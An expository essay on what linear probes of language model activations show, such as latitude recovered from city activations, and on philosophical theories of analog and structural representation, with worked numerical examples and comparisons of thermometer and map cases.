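# Probes and analog structure in language model activations

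## What probes measure and what is inferred from them

A language model predicts how a text continues by computing on long lists of numbers, and probing is a way to find out what information those numbers carry. A researcher runs many inputs through the model, records the numbers at some intermediate stage, and trains a small separate model, called a probe, to predict a property of each input from those numbers. The simplest probes can recover the latitude of a city, the year a historical figure died, a colour, a quantity or the state of a board game. In several of these cases, the recorded numbers, plotted as points, also form a pattern resembling a map, a line or a circle.

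The natural description of such results, that the model has a map inside it, is a stronger claim than it may seem. A map represents by its layout, so that distances on the paper stand for distances on the ground. Philosophers call roughly this sort of representation analog, but they disagree about what it requires. Whether language models have it therefore depends partly on the models and partly on how the concept is defined.

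### From token to activation

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector, or ordered list of numbers, for each one. A vector of three numbers marks a point in ordinary space, and a vector of 8,192 numbers marks a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions, where distance and angle are defined in the same way.

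A stack of layers then alters each token's vector. Each layer takes in the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the vector at any depth equals the original plus everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. All communication between layers goes through it. The vector for one token at one layer is an *activation*, and the space of all possible activations is *activation space*. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the last token's vector into a score for every item in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

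Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens, and it consists of several "heads" that work in parallel. To update token *i*, a head multiplies that token's vector xᵢ by a matrix Q to get a query, and multiplies the vector xⱼ of every token up to and including *i* by a matrix K to get keys. It then takes the dot product of the query with each key, multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. After a rescaling, a function called softmax turns these dot products into positive weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one. Two further matrices, V and O, determine what the head passes on:

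addition to xᵢ = O (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ)

The dot product is a step in the architecture where the outcome depends on how two activations relate to each other, as well as on each activation individually.

The second part of a layer, the feed-forward block, works on each token's vector separately. It expands the vector, often to four times its width, and contracts it again. *Formulation*, a set of course notes on the transformer (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), describes the units in the wide middle as pattern detectors. The more strongly a vector matches a unit's input weights, the more of that unit's output vector the block adds to the residual stream. The notes also describe Mor Geva's proposal that the block acts as a memory in which the input weights are keys and the output vectors are the stored values.

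A memory of that kind is stored in the model's *weights*, the entries of all these matrices. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular text. What the model has learned about Cairo remains in the weights even while it processes a soup recipe, but we can expect an activation to carry Cairo's latitude only when the text refers to Cairo. In *Representation in LLMs*, the philosopher Fintan Mallory distinguishes the contents of weights from the contents of activations for this reason, and allows that a network may represent things in both. The probes discussed here take activations as input, so their results are direct evidence about these temporary states and only indirect evidence about stored knowledge.

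Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special significance. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, rotate all the matrices that interact with it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The rotation changes the coordinates but preserves every distance and angle among the activations. This is a good reason to look for directions and arrangements in activation space rather than try to interpret individual coordinates.

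### How a probe is trained and tested

Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed probes as a general tool for studying neural networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of the image classifiers they studied, and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. The comparison depends on training only the probe and never the model under study, a rule that later work has kept.

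For a quantity such as latitude, a linear probe computes

estimate = Wx + b

where x is the activation, W is a list of weights with one entry for each coordinate of x, and b is a constant. (To predict latitude and longitude together, W needs two rows.) Training means choosing W and b so that the estimates come close to the known answers on a set of examples. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used ridge regression, which minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty discourages the probe from leaning on accidents of the sample.

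Suppose a model's activations had only three coordinates, and training a probe on a few hundred cities had produced W = (10, −5, 2) and b = 20. The researcher now tests the probe on three cities that were not in the training set.

| City | Activation | Probe's estimate | Latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | (3, −2, 1) | 62 | 60 |
| Cairo | (2, 2, −1) | 28 | 30 |
| Quito | (−1, 2, 2) | 4 | 0 |

For Oslo the sum is 10 × 3 + (−5) × (−2) + 2 × 1 + 20 = 62. The usual score for a set of such estimates is R², which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. Guessing the average latitude, 30, for all three cities gives squared errors of 900, 0 and 900, which total 1,800. The probe's squared errors are 4, 4 and 16, which total 24. R² is one minus the ratio of the probe's total to the total from guessing the average, here 1 − 24/1,800, or about 0.99. A perfect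 probe scores 1, a probe only as accurate as guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

The test has to use held-out cities because a probe on a real model has many adjustable weights. In Llama-2, the family of open models from Meta that Gurnee and Tegmark studied, activations have between 4,096 and 8,192 coordinates, and the probe has a weight for each one. Without a penalty, such a probe could match almost any set of numbers for a few thousand cities, including their latitudes in shuffled order. Accurate predictions for held-out cities are evidence that the probe has found a pattern that extends beyond its training examples. A property that a weighted sum recovers in this way is *linearly decodable*. The location of places around the world is linearly decodable in the largest Llama-2 model, with a held-out R² of 0.911.

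### Maps and lists

A more elaborate probe might recover more information than a weighted sum, but limiting the probe to a weighted sum tests whether the information is in an easily usable form. If only its presence mattered, one could look at the input instead of the activations. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no layer of a network can hold more information about the correct label than the layer before it. Yet when Alain and Bengio placed linear probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. The later layers had put the existing information into a form that a linear classifier could use. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion beside a raw printout of hexadecimal code. The code contains more information, but only the picture would help a person recognize the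 danger.

The classic statement of this point comes from cognitive science, in Larkin and Simon's *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). They call two representations informationally equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other. The two are computationally equivalent only if, in addition, whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is also quick and easy to infer from the other. A diagram and a list of sentences can be informationally equivalent without being computationally equivalent.

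If a list says that Paris is north of Lyon and Lyon is north of Marseille, a reader can work out that Paris is north of Marseille, but has to find the two sentences and combine them. With a thousand cities, the search becomes long. On a map, placing each city correctly relative to one other city also fixes its position relative to all the rest, so once the three cities are drawn, the map already shows that Paris is north of Marseille. In Larkin and Simon's terms, the diagram preserves geometric relations explicitly, whereas they have to be computed from the sentences.

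In *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp grants that an extremely long sentence could probably capture all the information in a map. In her view, the two formats differ in how users access the information and in how changing one part affects the whole. Moving one dot on a map also changes its distance from every other dot, whereas correcting one sentence in a list may require finding and correcting many others.

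Larkin and Simon add that the advantage of a diagram depends on the operations available to its user, and that physics students who have not learned to draw inferences from diagrams find them largely useless. Whether information is explicit therefore depends on the reader. For an activation, the reader may be a researcher's probe or a later part of the model.

A language model could in principle represent geography as a list of separate features or in an analog form. In the first case, its activation for "Cairo" might contain features for being in Egypt, being on the Nile and being a capital, and any later computation that needed the latitude would have to derive it from those features. In the second case, the activations for cities might be ordered by latitude. They would then encode which of two cities is further north, even if no text in the training data had compared them. Gurnee and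 Tegmark treat a version of the first case, with one feature for each country, as a rival explanation of their own results.

### The inference in five premises

The step from a good probe score to an inner map is seldom written out. In full it runs as follows.

1. A simple probe recovers a quantity from the model's activations.
2. What such a probe recovers is explicit in the activations, and not left for later computation.
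3. Activations for different values of the quantity are arranged so that relations among the activations match relations among the values.
4. A representation arranged in that way is analog.
5. The model's processing depends on those relations.

Conclusion: the model has analog, relationally explicit representations of the quantity.

Premise 1 is an experimental result, and it means little without the details of the experiment. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place within the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

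The argument for premise 2 is that a weighted sum is about the simplest way to read information from activations. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, quote an influential 2022 statement of the idea, that if a layer represents a feature linearly, a neuron in the next layer can select it in a single step. Papers that use the same technique differ on whether to call the information explicit or implicit. Gurnee and Tegmark take some of their results as evidence that the model "explicitly represents space and time", while *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes linear probes as a means of discovering "implicitly encoded information". The second phrase may mean only that nobody can see the information by looking at the numbers. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in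 *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point to a further inference, often left unstated, that if a quantity is linearly decodable, the network has learned it as an axis of its representation.

Premise 3 shifts the subject from single activations to sets of them. It posits a structure-preserving map, or homomorphism, in which order among latitudes, for example, corresponds to some order among activations. The invented cities show that this can mean more than one thing. Subtracting Cairo's activation from Oslo's gives (1, −4, 2), and applying the probe's weights to this difference gives 34, an estimate of how many degrees further north Oslo lies (the true figure is 30). Any accurate linear probe can estimate differences in this way because the constant b cancels. But the distances between the whole activations are about 4.6 from Oslo to Cairo, 4.2 from Cairo to Quito and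 5.7 from Oslo to Quito. If the three points lay on a straight line in order of latitude, the last distance would be 8.8. In this example, relations along the probe's direction follow latitude closely, but relations among the whole activations follow it only loosely. A defender of premise 3 therefore has to specify which relations the map preserves.

Premise 4 is philosophical. In *Structural and Analog Representation*, Corey Maley starts from the liquid thermometer, whose column grows taller as the temperature rises. A digital display only changes its string of symbols, from "73" to "74". His full paper, *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, extends the account from thermometers and hourglasses to photographs, maps and three-dimensional models. On this view, a representation is analog when variation in it mirrors variation in what it represents.

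Mallory argues that a relation between two internal states can mirror a relation in the world without representing it. It represents that relation only if some operation in the system exploits it, and he names attention, which uses dot products, as an operation that can. Premise 5 asserts that this kind of use occurs. As Gurnee and Tegmark say of their own method, a probe score alone does not establish this, because the probe is supplied by the researcher and is not part of the model. Steering, in which researchers change an activation during processing and observe what the model does next, provides more direct evidence.

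The phrase "relationally explicit" in the conclusion has no settled definition in either literature. Here, it describes a set of representations from which a specified simple reader can recover relations among the represented things, using relations among the *vehicles*, the physical or computational states that represent them. In the invented example, the vehicles are the three activations, the relation between two of them is their difference, and the reader is the weighted sum that turns this difference into degrees of latitude. The same activations may not be relationally explicit for a different reader, such as a particular attention head in a later layer.

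## What makes a representation analog

According to premise 4, a representation is analog if relations among its vehicles match relations among the things it represents. Philosophers have offered at least four theories of what makes a representation analog, and only some of them support the premise. An ordinary mercury thermometer is analog according to all four. The theories differ on unusual thermometers and maps that philosophers have invented, each of which differs from an ordinary one in a single respect.

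### Smooth variation

The mercury in a thermometer can stop at any height, and each height represents a different temperature. Nelson Goodman turned this observation into a definition in *Languages of Art* (1968). He called a system analog if it is dense, meaning that between any two vehicles there could be a third, and between any two represented values there is a third. John Haugeland also based his account on smooth variation, which he called "everybody's aboriginal, intuitive idea of analog systems". Kulvicki's *Analog Representation and the Parts Principle* (2014) starts from this remark.

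If a representation had to be dense to be analog, language model activations could not be analog. Digital hardware stores each coordinate of an activation in a fixed number of bits, so there are no values between two neighbouring ones, and no set of activations can be dense.

Many theorists reject the requirement that analog representations be continuous, because some plainly analog devices move in steps. A watch's second hand may jump once a second, and it still shows the time by its angle. David Lewis gives another example in *Analog and Digital* (1971). Some analog computers take in a number as an electrical resistance, so that 137 ohms stands for 137. The operator might set the resistance by sliding a contact along a wire, or by turning a switch that adds one-ohm resistors to the circuit one at a time. Lewis regards the computer as analog in both cases.

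His other example is an imaginary device for multiplying x by y. One container holds x grams of fluid, which drains at a constant rate. Until it runs out, more fluid flows from a reserve into an empty container at a rate proportional to y, so the amount collected is proportional to x times y. The device works the same way, and is just as analog, with one-gram metal pellets instead of fluid. *Analog Computation and Representation* (Maley, 2020) makes the same case with historical components, and an article from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS) describes one of them. Its rotating contacts produced voltages that jumped from one value to the next, with gaps between, and six volts still represented the number six.

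Density also admits systems that nobody would call analog. Kulvicki imagines taking a thousand small ranges of temperature and reassigning them at random to different parts of a mercury column. The column still varies smoothly, and every height still has its own temperature, but the thermometer is useless because nobody can measure a height exactly. On a normal thermometer, a reader who sees the mercury between the marks for 73 and 74 degrees knows that the temperature lies in that range, but on Kulvicki's a tiny error in reading the height could cause an error of any size in the temperature. A smooth system is therefore readable only if nearby vehicles have nearby contents. Kulvicki concludes that this match of structure makes representations analog, and that they are typically smooth only because smooth systems cannot work without the match.

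### Magnitudes that increase together

Lewis proposes that analog representation of numbers is representation by physical magnitudes that a good formulation of physics would treat as basic, or that can be defined from a few basic ones with little arithmetic. The restriction is needed because the usual formula, "representation by physical magnitudes", also covers digital computers. Suppose the voltages on 36 pairs of wires are read as a binary numeral, with 1 for each positive voltage and 0 for each negative one. The number this numeral denotes is itself a magnitude, since it can be defined from the voltages by arithmetic. Lewis's restriction excludes this magnitude but allows resistance, even when rounded to the nearest ohm.

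A small version of the example shows why the restriction matters for probes. Suppose three wires each carry 0 or 5 volts and together encode the numbers 0 to 7 in binary. Five is 101, so its voltages are (5, 0, 5). A linear probe with weights 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 5, and it decodes the other seven numbers correctly too. Its R² is 1, even though the code is a textbook case of digital representation. The vehicles, taken as whole voltage patterns, are not arranged in numerical order. Three (0, 5, 5) and four (5, 0, 0) are about 8.7 volts apart, while zero and four are only 5 volts apart.

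One could object that the choice of coordinates in a transformer's residual stream is arbitrary, so a weighted sum of coordinates is as basic as any single coordinate. By that standard, the same binary code in a residual stream would contain an analog magnitude along the probe's direction. Whether that magnitude represents anything would then depend on whether some part of the model uses it.

The fullest version of the magnitude theory is Corey Maley's. According to Maley, in *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts* (2023), a representation R of a quantity Q is analog, with resolution r, if and only if it meets two conditions:

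1. R has some property P, and the amount of P specifies Q.
2. P depends on Q through a monotonic function f, which is also a homomorphism from Q to P. If f is increasing and two amounts P₁ < P₂ differ by at least r, then Q₁ < Q₂. In the other direction, Q₁ ≤ Q₂ guarantees only that P₁ ≤ P₂. (If f is decreasing, the order of the P values reverses.)

If the height of a thermometer's column is a monotonically increasing function of temperature, the column may stay still as the temperature rises, but it cannot fall. Suppose the column moves only in steps of one centimetre, one for each degree. It may not move when the temperature rises from 20.2 to 20.4 degrees, but if the column has risen, the temperature must have risen too.

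These pauses are Maley's main reason for preferring homomorphism to isomorphism. An isomorphism is a structure-preserving map that pairs the items of two sets one to one, so the sets must be equally large. The second hand has 60 positions, but a minute contains far more instants. A homomorphism can map all the instants between the fifteenth and sixteenth ticks to a single position. Another can map them to positions on a stopwatch that counts milliseconds, which has 60,000 positions for the same minute. Maley wants to say that the watch and the stopwatch represent the same thing at different resolutions. His other reason comes from measurement theory. Under a one-to-one map, two vehicles that represent the number five would have to be the same vehicle, but equal lengths on two different slide rules can both represent five.

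Neither reason is decisive. The slide-rule problem disappears if the vehicle is a type of length, which many slide rules can share. Maley also allows treating everything between two ticks as a single content, which would make the map one-to-one again. The choice mostly affects how one describes coarse representations. A model whose activations separate Oslo from Cairo but not Oslo from its suburbs would have a low-resolution analog representation of latitude, which is easy to describe as a homomorphism.

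It is also easy to make a mapping preserve structure by inventing an order. *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* gives an example in which heights of 12 cm, 44 cm and 5 cm represent 0 °C, 1 °C and 2 °C. If the heights are ordered so that 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5, the mapping preserves the order of the temperatures, so it is technically a homomorphism. To exclude such cases, Maley requires the mapping to preserve the natural order of magnitudes, from less to more.

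### Readings at every level of detail

Kulvicki starts from how people use analog representations. Someone who looks at a thermometer may want to know the exact temperature, whether the roads will freeze, or whether it is warm enough to swim. Each question corresponds to a range of temperatures, and each range corresponds to a range of heights of the liquid in the thermometer. The phrase "the freezing point of water" also picks out an exact temperature, which is below 40 degrees, but no feature of the phrase stands for being below 40. For Kulvicki, a representation is analog if less specific descriptions of the vehicle map readily onto less specific descriptions of the content, and if there are more of these descriptions than its users ordinarily need.

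On Kulvicki's account, a thermometer that moves in one-degree steps easily counts as analog. One with only two heights, short below freezing and tall otherwise, does not, because there is almost nothing to abstract from. Kulvicki notes that Maley's account would make this device analog too. He accepts that the border is vague and depends on the user's purposes. Katz (2016), in *Analog representations and their users*, goes further, arguing that only a scheme together with its user can be analog or not.

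In a language model, the users of a representation are later parts of the model. Suppose latitude varies along one direction in activation space. A feed-forward unit could take a weighted sum along this direction and respond only above a threshold set to detect places north of 45°N. Another unit with a lower threshold could detect places north of the equator. Later layers would then have the kind of access that Kulvicki describes.

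### Rules and lists

Each of these theories looks at which vehicles go with which contents. Lee, Myers and Rabin (2022), in *The Structure of Analog Representation*, argue that one must also ask how a system gets from the vehicle to the content. They compare two mathematical expressions:

f(x) = x²
g(x) = √((x² + 3)(x² − 2) + 6 − x²)

The expression under the root in g multiplies out to x⁴, so f and g give the same answer for every x but calculate it differently. Mathematicians usually treat them as one function. Lee and colleagues use pairs of cases to argue that representational systems should be distinguished by their methods of calculation, which they call rules.

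Two maps use the same 100 shades of red to represent the same 100 population densities. The structural map has one rule, that darker means denser. The stipulated map has a list that assigns a density to each shade separately, and the darker shades all happen to be assigned higher densities. Lee and colleagues regard the structural map as analog and the stipulated map as symbolic.

According to the rulebound structure theory, a system is analog to the extent that its rules take relations among vehicles (such as heights) to relations among contents (such as temperatures). Any relation that figures in the rules may count. The theory is motivated by examples of thermometers that each pair 100 heights with 100 temperatures. In the mercury thermometer, taller means warmer. The scrambled thermometer uses a list in no particular order. The lucky scrambled thermometer also uses a random list, which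 happens to match the mercury thermometer in every entry, but the theory counts it as no more analog than the scrambled one. *On representing information* (Frigerio, Giordani and Mari, 2013) had already required an isomorphism in the interpretation itself, but this condition concerns only which inputs are paired with which outputs, so it cannot exclude the lucky thermometer.

The hardest case for the theory is the gruesome thermometer. Its assignments look random, but they follow a rule about being "schwarmer", an invented relation on which 92 °C is schwarmer than 70 °C and 70 °C is schwarmer than 80 °C. Lee and colleagues leave two replies open. Perhaps only natural relations count, which is close to Maley's position. Or perhaps the thermometer is analog and only seems not to be because people don't sort temperatures that way. If the second reply is right, a network could have a systematic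 code built on relations that no interpretability researcher would think to test.

| Case | Density | Magnitudes (Maley) | Abstraction (Kulvicki) | Rules (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth column, taller means warmer | analog | analog | analog | analog |
| 100 heights, taller means warmer | not analog | analog | analog | analog |
| Smooth column, scrambled | analog | not analog | not analog | not analog |
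| 100 heights, list that happens to be in order | not analog | analog | analog | not analog |
| 100 heights, ordered only by an invented relation | not analog | not analog | not analog | depends on whether the relation must be natural |
| Two heights, below freezing or not | not analog | analog, at very low resolution | not analog | analog only if the rule concerns height, and then barely |

### Degrees of being analog

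Isomorphism either holds or fails, but a map with one mistake seems much more analog than a random one. Lee and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with three measures.

*Mirroring* is the share of the system that satisfies the isomorphism. If two entries in the structural population map are swapped, the darkest shade stands for the second-densest population and the second-darkest shade for the densest. Removing the darkest shade and the population it stands for leaves everything else in order. This keeps 198 of the system's 200 elements (100 shades and 100 densities), so its mirroring score is 198/200, or 0.99. A system whose rules don't involve relations scores 0, even if its list is orderly.

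Mirroring penalizes small local errors more than R² does. If a probe ranks 100 shades but swaps every neighbouring pair (the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on), only one shade of each pair can stay, and mirroring falls to 0.5. Each estimate is off by only one rank, so the squared errors total 100, compared with 83,325 for always guessing the average rank, and R² is about 0.999. A high R² therefore shows that the broad order is right, but not how well the model separates neighbours.

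*Purity* measures what share of the system's distinctions come from structure. In a system called City Populations, ten letters stand for ten cities, and each letter comes in three sizes for small, medium and large populations. The order of sizes always matches the order of populations, so mirroring is 1. But big A and big B have the same size relations to everything else, so only the arbitrary choice of letters distinguishes Athens from Beijing. Lee and colleagues count three structural profiles (the sizes) and ten nominal ones (the letters), and divide the structural profiles by the total, which gives a purity of 3/(3 + 10), or about 0.23. In the mercury thermometer, every height has its own place in the order, so purity is 1.

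*Mass* is the number of structural profiles. A heat map with 1,000 colours and one with 10 can both have perfect mirroring and purity, but their masses are 1,000 and 10.

Activations for cities are probably closest to another case from Lee and colleagues, a thermometer whose column also changes colour to show whether the sky is clear, partly cloudy or overcast. With 100 heights and three colours, the thermometer's purity is 100/103. Lee and colleagues group all columns of the same height, whatever their colour, and the grouped system is perfectly analog. Grouping by colour instead gives a perfectly symbolic system. A linear probe for latitude does something similar when it treats all activations with the same weighted sum as equal, whatever else they encode. A good probe score is therefore evidence about latitude, and the rest of the activation may be as arbitrary as the letters in City Populations.

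### The same pairs from different rules

A probe learns only from pairs of activations and correct values, and the mercury thermometer and the lucky scrambled thermometer would produce the same pairs. If the rulebound theory is right, even a perfect probe score cannot by itself show that a model has an analog representation, because a systematic code and a list with the same entries would get the same score.

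The chance that a random list of 100 entries is in perfect order is one in 100 factorial, or about one in 10¹⁵⁸, so literal luck is not a serious worry. The stipulated population map is a more realistic comparison, since a list can be in order without any luck. Training might store each city's location separately and still arrange the stored vectors geographically, for instance because one later computation has to work on all of them. Testing the probe on held-out cities does not rule this out, because the model's training data included those cities too.

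In a note to *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley says that he makes no claim about how a representation comes to mirror its object, and that only the relationship matters. A good practical argument for this view is that any mechanism that can use the order of shades in the structural map can use it equally well in the stipulated one, and will reach the same conclusions about population. On this view, a probe provides the right kind of evidence, and the remaining questions are whether the pattern is as regular as it looks and whether the vehicles represent anything at all.

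Lee and colleagues say that their measures can be used without their rules. Mirroring would then be the share of pairs in the largest subset that is in the right order. This changes the baseline, though. In a random list of 100, the longest ascending sequence that can be formed by skipping entries averages about a sixth of the list, so a scrambled map would score roughly 0.17.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Maley also requires more than a finite set of pairs. He says that a bar graph, which never changes, is analog because the bar *would* have been taller if the value had been higher. This claim is about cases that have not occurred, which a rule covers but a list may not. For a shade between two existing ones, the structural map implies a density between theirs, while the stipulated map implies nothing until someone adds an entry.

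### What the rule might be in a network

Nobody wrote the rules of a trained network, and Lee and colleagues stay neutral about what rules are, except that they need not be expressible in words. On the rulebound theory, whether a representation is analog depends on the step from vehicle to content, rather than on how the vehicle was produced. For a map, that step is the way people read it, so a map is analog even if a cartographer plotted its cities one at a time from a table of coordinates. Similarly, the computation that produces a network's activation for a city must be something like a list, since the name "Cairo" does not reveal a latitude, but this does not rule out the activation being analog.

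In a network, the corresponding step is how later layers use the activation. Two networks could have identical activations for 100 temperatures, spaced evenly along a line, but use them differently. In one, a single unit takes a weighted sum and passes the result on. In the other, 100 units each respond to one of the activations and output a stored answer. A probe cannot distinguish the networks because it reads only the activations. Given an activation halfway between those for 34 and 35 degrees, the first network gives the result for 34.5. The second gives the answer for 34 or 35 if its units respond all or nothing. If their responses are graded, it blends the two answers and also gives a result near 34.5. A list with graded matching therefore behaves locally like a rule. Real networks, whose units mostly have graded responses, may fall anywhere between the two.

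Lee and colleagues suggest a further criterion when they discuss the advantages of analog systems, which can express a lot relative to how complex they are to interpret. Learning that darker means denser, together with a few examples, is nearly enough to learn the whole structural map, whereas a code that assigns 100 random inkblots to 100 fruits takes 100 separate lessons. For a network, one could ask how complex the reading step must be and whether that complexity grows with the number of values. Analog systems are less flexible, however, because changing a rule alters many contents at once, while an entry in a list can be corrected on its own.

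### Quantities without an overall order

Latitude, temperature and population all run from less to more, but hues form a cycle. Red is neither more nor less than green, and going from red through yellow, green and blue leads back to red. The days of the week also form a cycle, and researchers have found them arranged in circles in the activations of some language models.

Maley's definition, as it stands, does not fit cyclic cases such as the days of the week. He requires a magnitude to have a total order, so that of any two different values, one is greater. A weighted sum of activations that rises along one part of a circle must fall along another, so no such property of the vehicle can be a monotonic function of the day. His example of a ticking watch has the same problem when the hand passes from 59 to 0, unless one restricts the content to time within the minute. He suggests a partial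 answer for colour, which is to break it down into three separate variations, such as the amounts of red, green and blue, each of which has an order. Weekdays have no such components. The nearest substitute is the number of days between two weekdays, which is a magnitude but describes the pair rather than either day.

Kulvicki's theory does not require an order from less to more. Arcs of the circle can stand for runs of days, such as the weekend or the middle of the week. The seven points give 35 arcs of two to six days. Whether this is enough to make the representation analog would depend, as always for Kulvicki, on what its users need.

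Lee and colleagues built their theory partly with hue in mind, and they count a photograph, which represents hues with hues, as a plain case of analog representation. Their definitions allow relations among any number of items. For the days of the week, a suitable relation holds among three days. For example, going forward from Monday, one reaches Wednesday before Saturday. If the rule is that clockwise means later, all seven points have distinct places in the structure, and the system has perfect mirroring, perfect purity and a mass of 7.

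There is only one way to match 100 heights one to one with 100 temperatures so that taller always means warmer. Seven points on a circle, however, can be matched with the seven days of the week in seven ways that preserve their cyclic order, one for each rotation. That order fixes how the days relate to one another, but something else has to determine which point is Monday.

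## When relations between internal states represent relations in the world

Most sets of internal states can be matched with things in the world in far more ways than the seven that preserve the order of the weekdays. A match between a language model's activations and the geography of the world may therefore be one of very many, and the model may not use it.

Philosophers discuss this problem in connection with structural representation. Chris Swoyer's 1991 definition, quoted in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, requires the relations among the parts of a representation to mirror the relations among the parts of what it represents. Shea's stricter definition, in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, says that a structural representation is a complex representation in which a relation between vehicles itself represents a relation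 between the things they stand for. For example, the distance between two dots on a map represents the distance between two cities. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* objects that this is narrower than the usual sense in the mind sciences, in which the relation between vehicles need not itself represent anything. This section uses the narrower sense because it distinguishes a relation that represents something from one that only happens to match.

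### Why a match is not enough

Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, states the matching condition formally. Let f be a function that assigns a thing in the world to each vehicle, V a relation between vehicles, and H a relation between things. The two structures correspond if, for every pair of vehicles,

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

For a thermometer, V could be "taller than" and H "warmer than".

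The mathematician Max Newman raised the classic difficulty in 1928, in a criticism of Bertrand Russell. If any relation may serve as V, the condition is trivially easy to meet, because one can always invent an order that fits, as in Maley's example of heights that represent temperatures in a made-up order. The same is true for any relation on any set of things, provided there are enough vehicles. The claim that some relation among the vehicles mirrors geography therefore implies only that there are enough vehicles.

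Maley requires the match to preserve the natural order of magnitudes. This rules out invented orders, but it helps less with activations, because each direction in activation space puts them in a natural order. With thousands of dimensions, one direction may order a thousand cities by latitude and another by their mayors' surnames. Only testing on held-out cities can distinguish a real pattern from an accidental one.

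However, a match can be perfectly regular without representing anything. *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* gives the example of a statue of Nikola Tesla in the author's office. The statue's temperature probably rises and falls with that of the surrounding air, but the statue does not represent the air's temperature.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, borrows another example from an earlier paper by Shea. Suppose that neurons differ slightly in colour, and that someone pairs them with objects in the environment so that the neurons' relative hues preserve some relation among the objects. The hues still don't represent that relation, because no process in the brain uses the difference in hue between two neurons. Similarly, a researcher might find that the distance between two activations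 closely follows distance on the ground, even if it doesn't affect anything the model does.

### The bee dance and the map

A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance in which the number of waggles indicates how far away the nectar is. Similar dances therefore have similar contents. Shea calls a family of representations like this *organised*, a term he takes from Peter Godfrey-Smith. He contrasts it with Paul Revere's lantern signal, in which one lantern meant the British were coming by land and two meant by sea. That system would have worked equally well with the meanings swapped. If the brightness of a lantern had signalled the size of the army, the signals would have formed an organised family.

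Shea rejects the comparison some theorists have made between the bee dance and a map. A bee that watches a dance responds only to the waggles in that dance. "No two dances are ever considered together", so nothing in the hive responds to the relation between a dance of three waggles and a dance of four. That relation mirrors a relation between distances but does not represent it.

Organisation has its own advantages. A single mechanism can deal with every distance, including distances that never arose while the system was evolving, and a small error in the signal causes only a small error in the flight. Shea mainly adds that organised families are useful for computation. If the firing rates of two neurons represent the numbers of objects in two groups, a third neuron that fires at the sum of the two rates represents the total. The circuit works because similar rates stand for similar numbers,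 but no relation between the first two neurons represents anything. A causal description of the circuit needs only their individual rates.

A linear probe for latitude also takes one activation at a time and produces one number. If the model's later layers also use the activations one at a time, the model has an organised family of representations for latitude, with all the advantages just described, but no structural representation of it. A plot of the activations would look the same whether or not the later layers used the relations between them.

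Shea thinks that representations in deep neural networks are typically, but not always, organised. Later processing might, for example, divide activation space into ten regions and treat all the points in a region alike. The regions would then work as arbitrary symbols, like the lanterns, and distances within a region would have no meaning. A network could also combine arbitrary and organised representation, using the region to represent an object's category and the position within the region to represent its size.

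### One kind of representation or two

In 2026, Maley and Mallory debated whether analog and structural representation are different kinds. Maley argues that they are the same. An ordinary thermometer represents how temperature varies over time. A grid of thermometers read at the same moment amounts to a heat map, which represents how temperature varies across two dimensions of space. Adding thermometers does not seem to change the kind of representation, so if the heat map is structural, the single thermometer should be too.

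*Structural Representation is Analog Representation* also argues for distinguishing representations from the computations that use them. A simple anemometer represents wind speed by how fast its head rotates, and computes little more than a running average. The Norden bombsight, a device for aiming bombs from aircraft, represented wind speed by the angle of a dial. Several thousand moving parts used that angle to help calculate the heading and the release point. Both devices represent wind speed in analog form, even though their computations differ enormously.

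Mallory accepts part of this. He had defined both kinds of representation by partial isomorphism, which pairs vehicles and contents one to one, and he now agrees that homomorphism is the better notion. But he maps vehicles to contents, which allows for redundancy because two vehicles can share a content, whereas Maley maps contents to vehicles, so two contents can share a vehicle, as Oslo and its suburbs might. An account of language models probably needs to allow for redundancy as well, because the activation for "Cairo" varies from one text to another while Cairo's latitude stays the same.

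Mallory still maintains that there are two kinds, because analog structure becomes structural representation only when some operation, such as attention's dot product, acts on the relations between vehicles. Adding thermometers to a grid is not enough, because a medium can have any number of dimensions and no operation that responds to them. Mallory contrasts transformers with recurrent networks, an older design that compresses everything it has read into one vector and, he says, has no operation for computing relations between embeddings.

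The best counterexample to Maley's view is one of his own cases. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. Artiga points out that this layout may exist only to save energy, since cells that need strong connections take less energy to connect if they are close together. If so, the animal would see just as well if the cells were moved but kept their connections. Each neuron would still represent light from a particular place, but the distances between neurons would represent nothing. Maley says that he is only classifying things that we already have reason to regard as representations. In V1 we have reason to regard the neurons as representations, but perhaps not the distances between them, and the representation would be structural only because of those distances.

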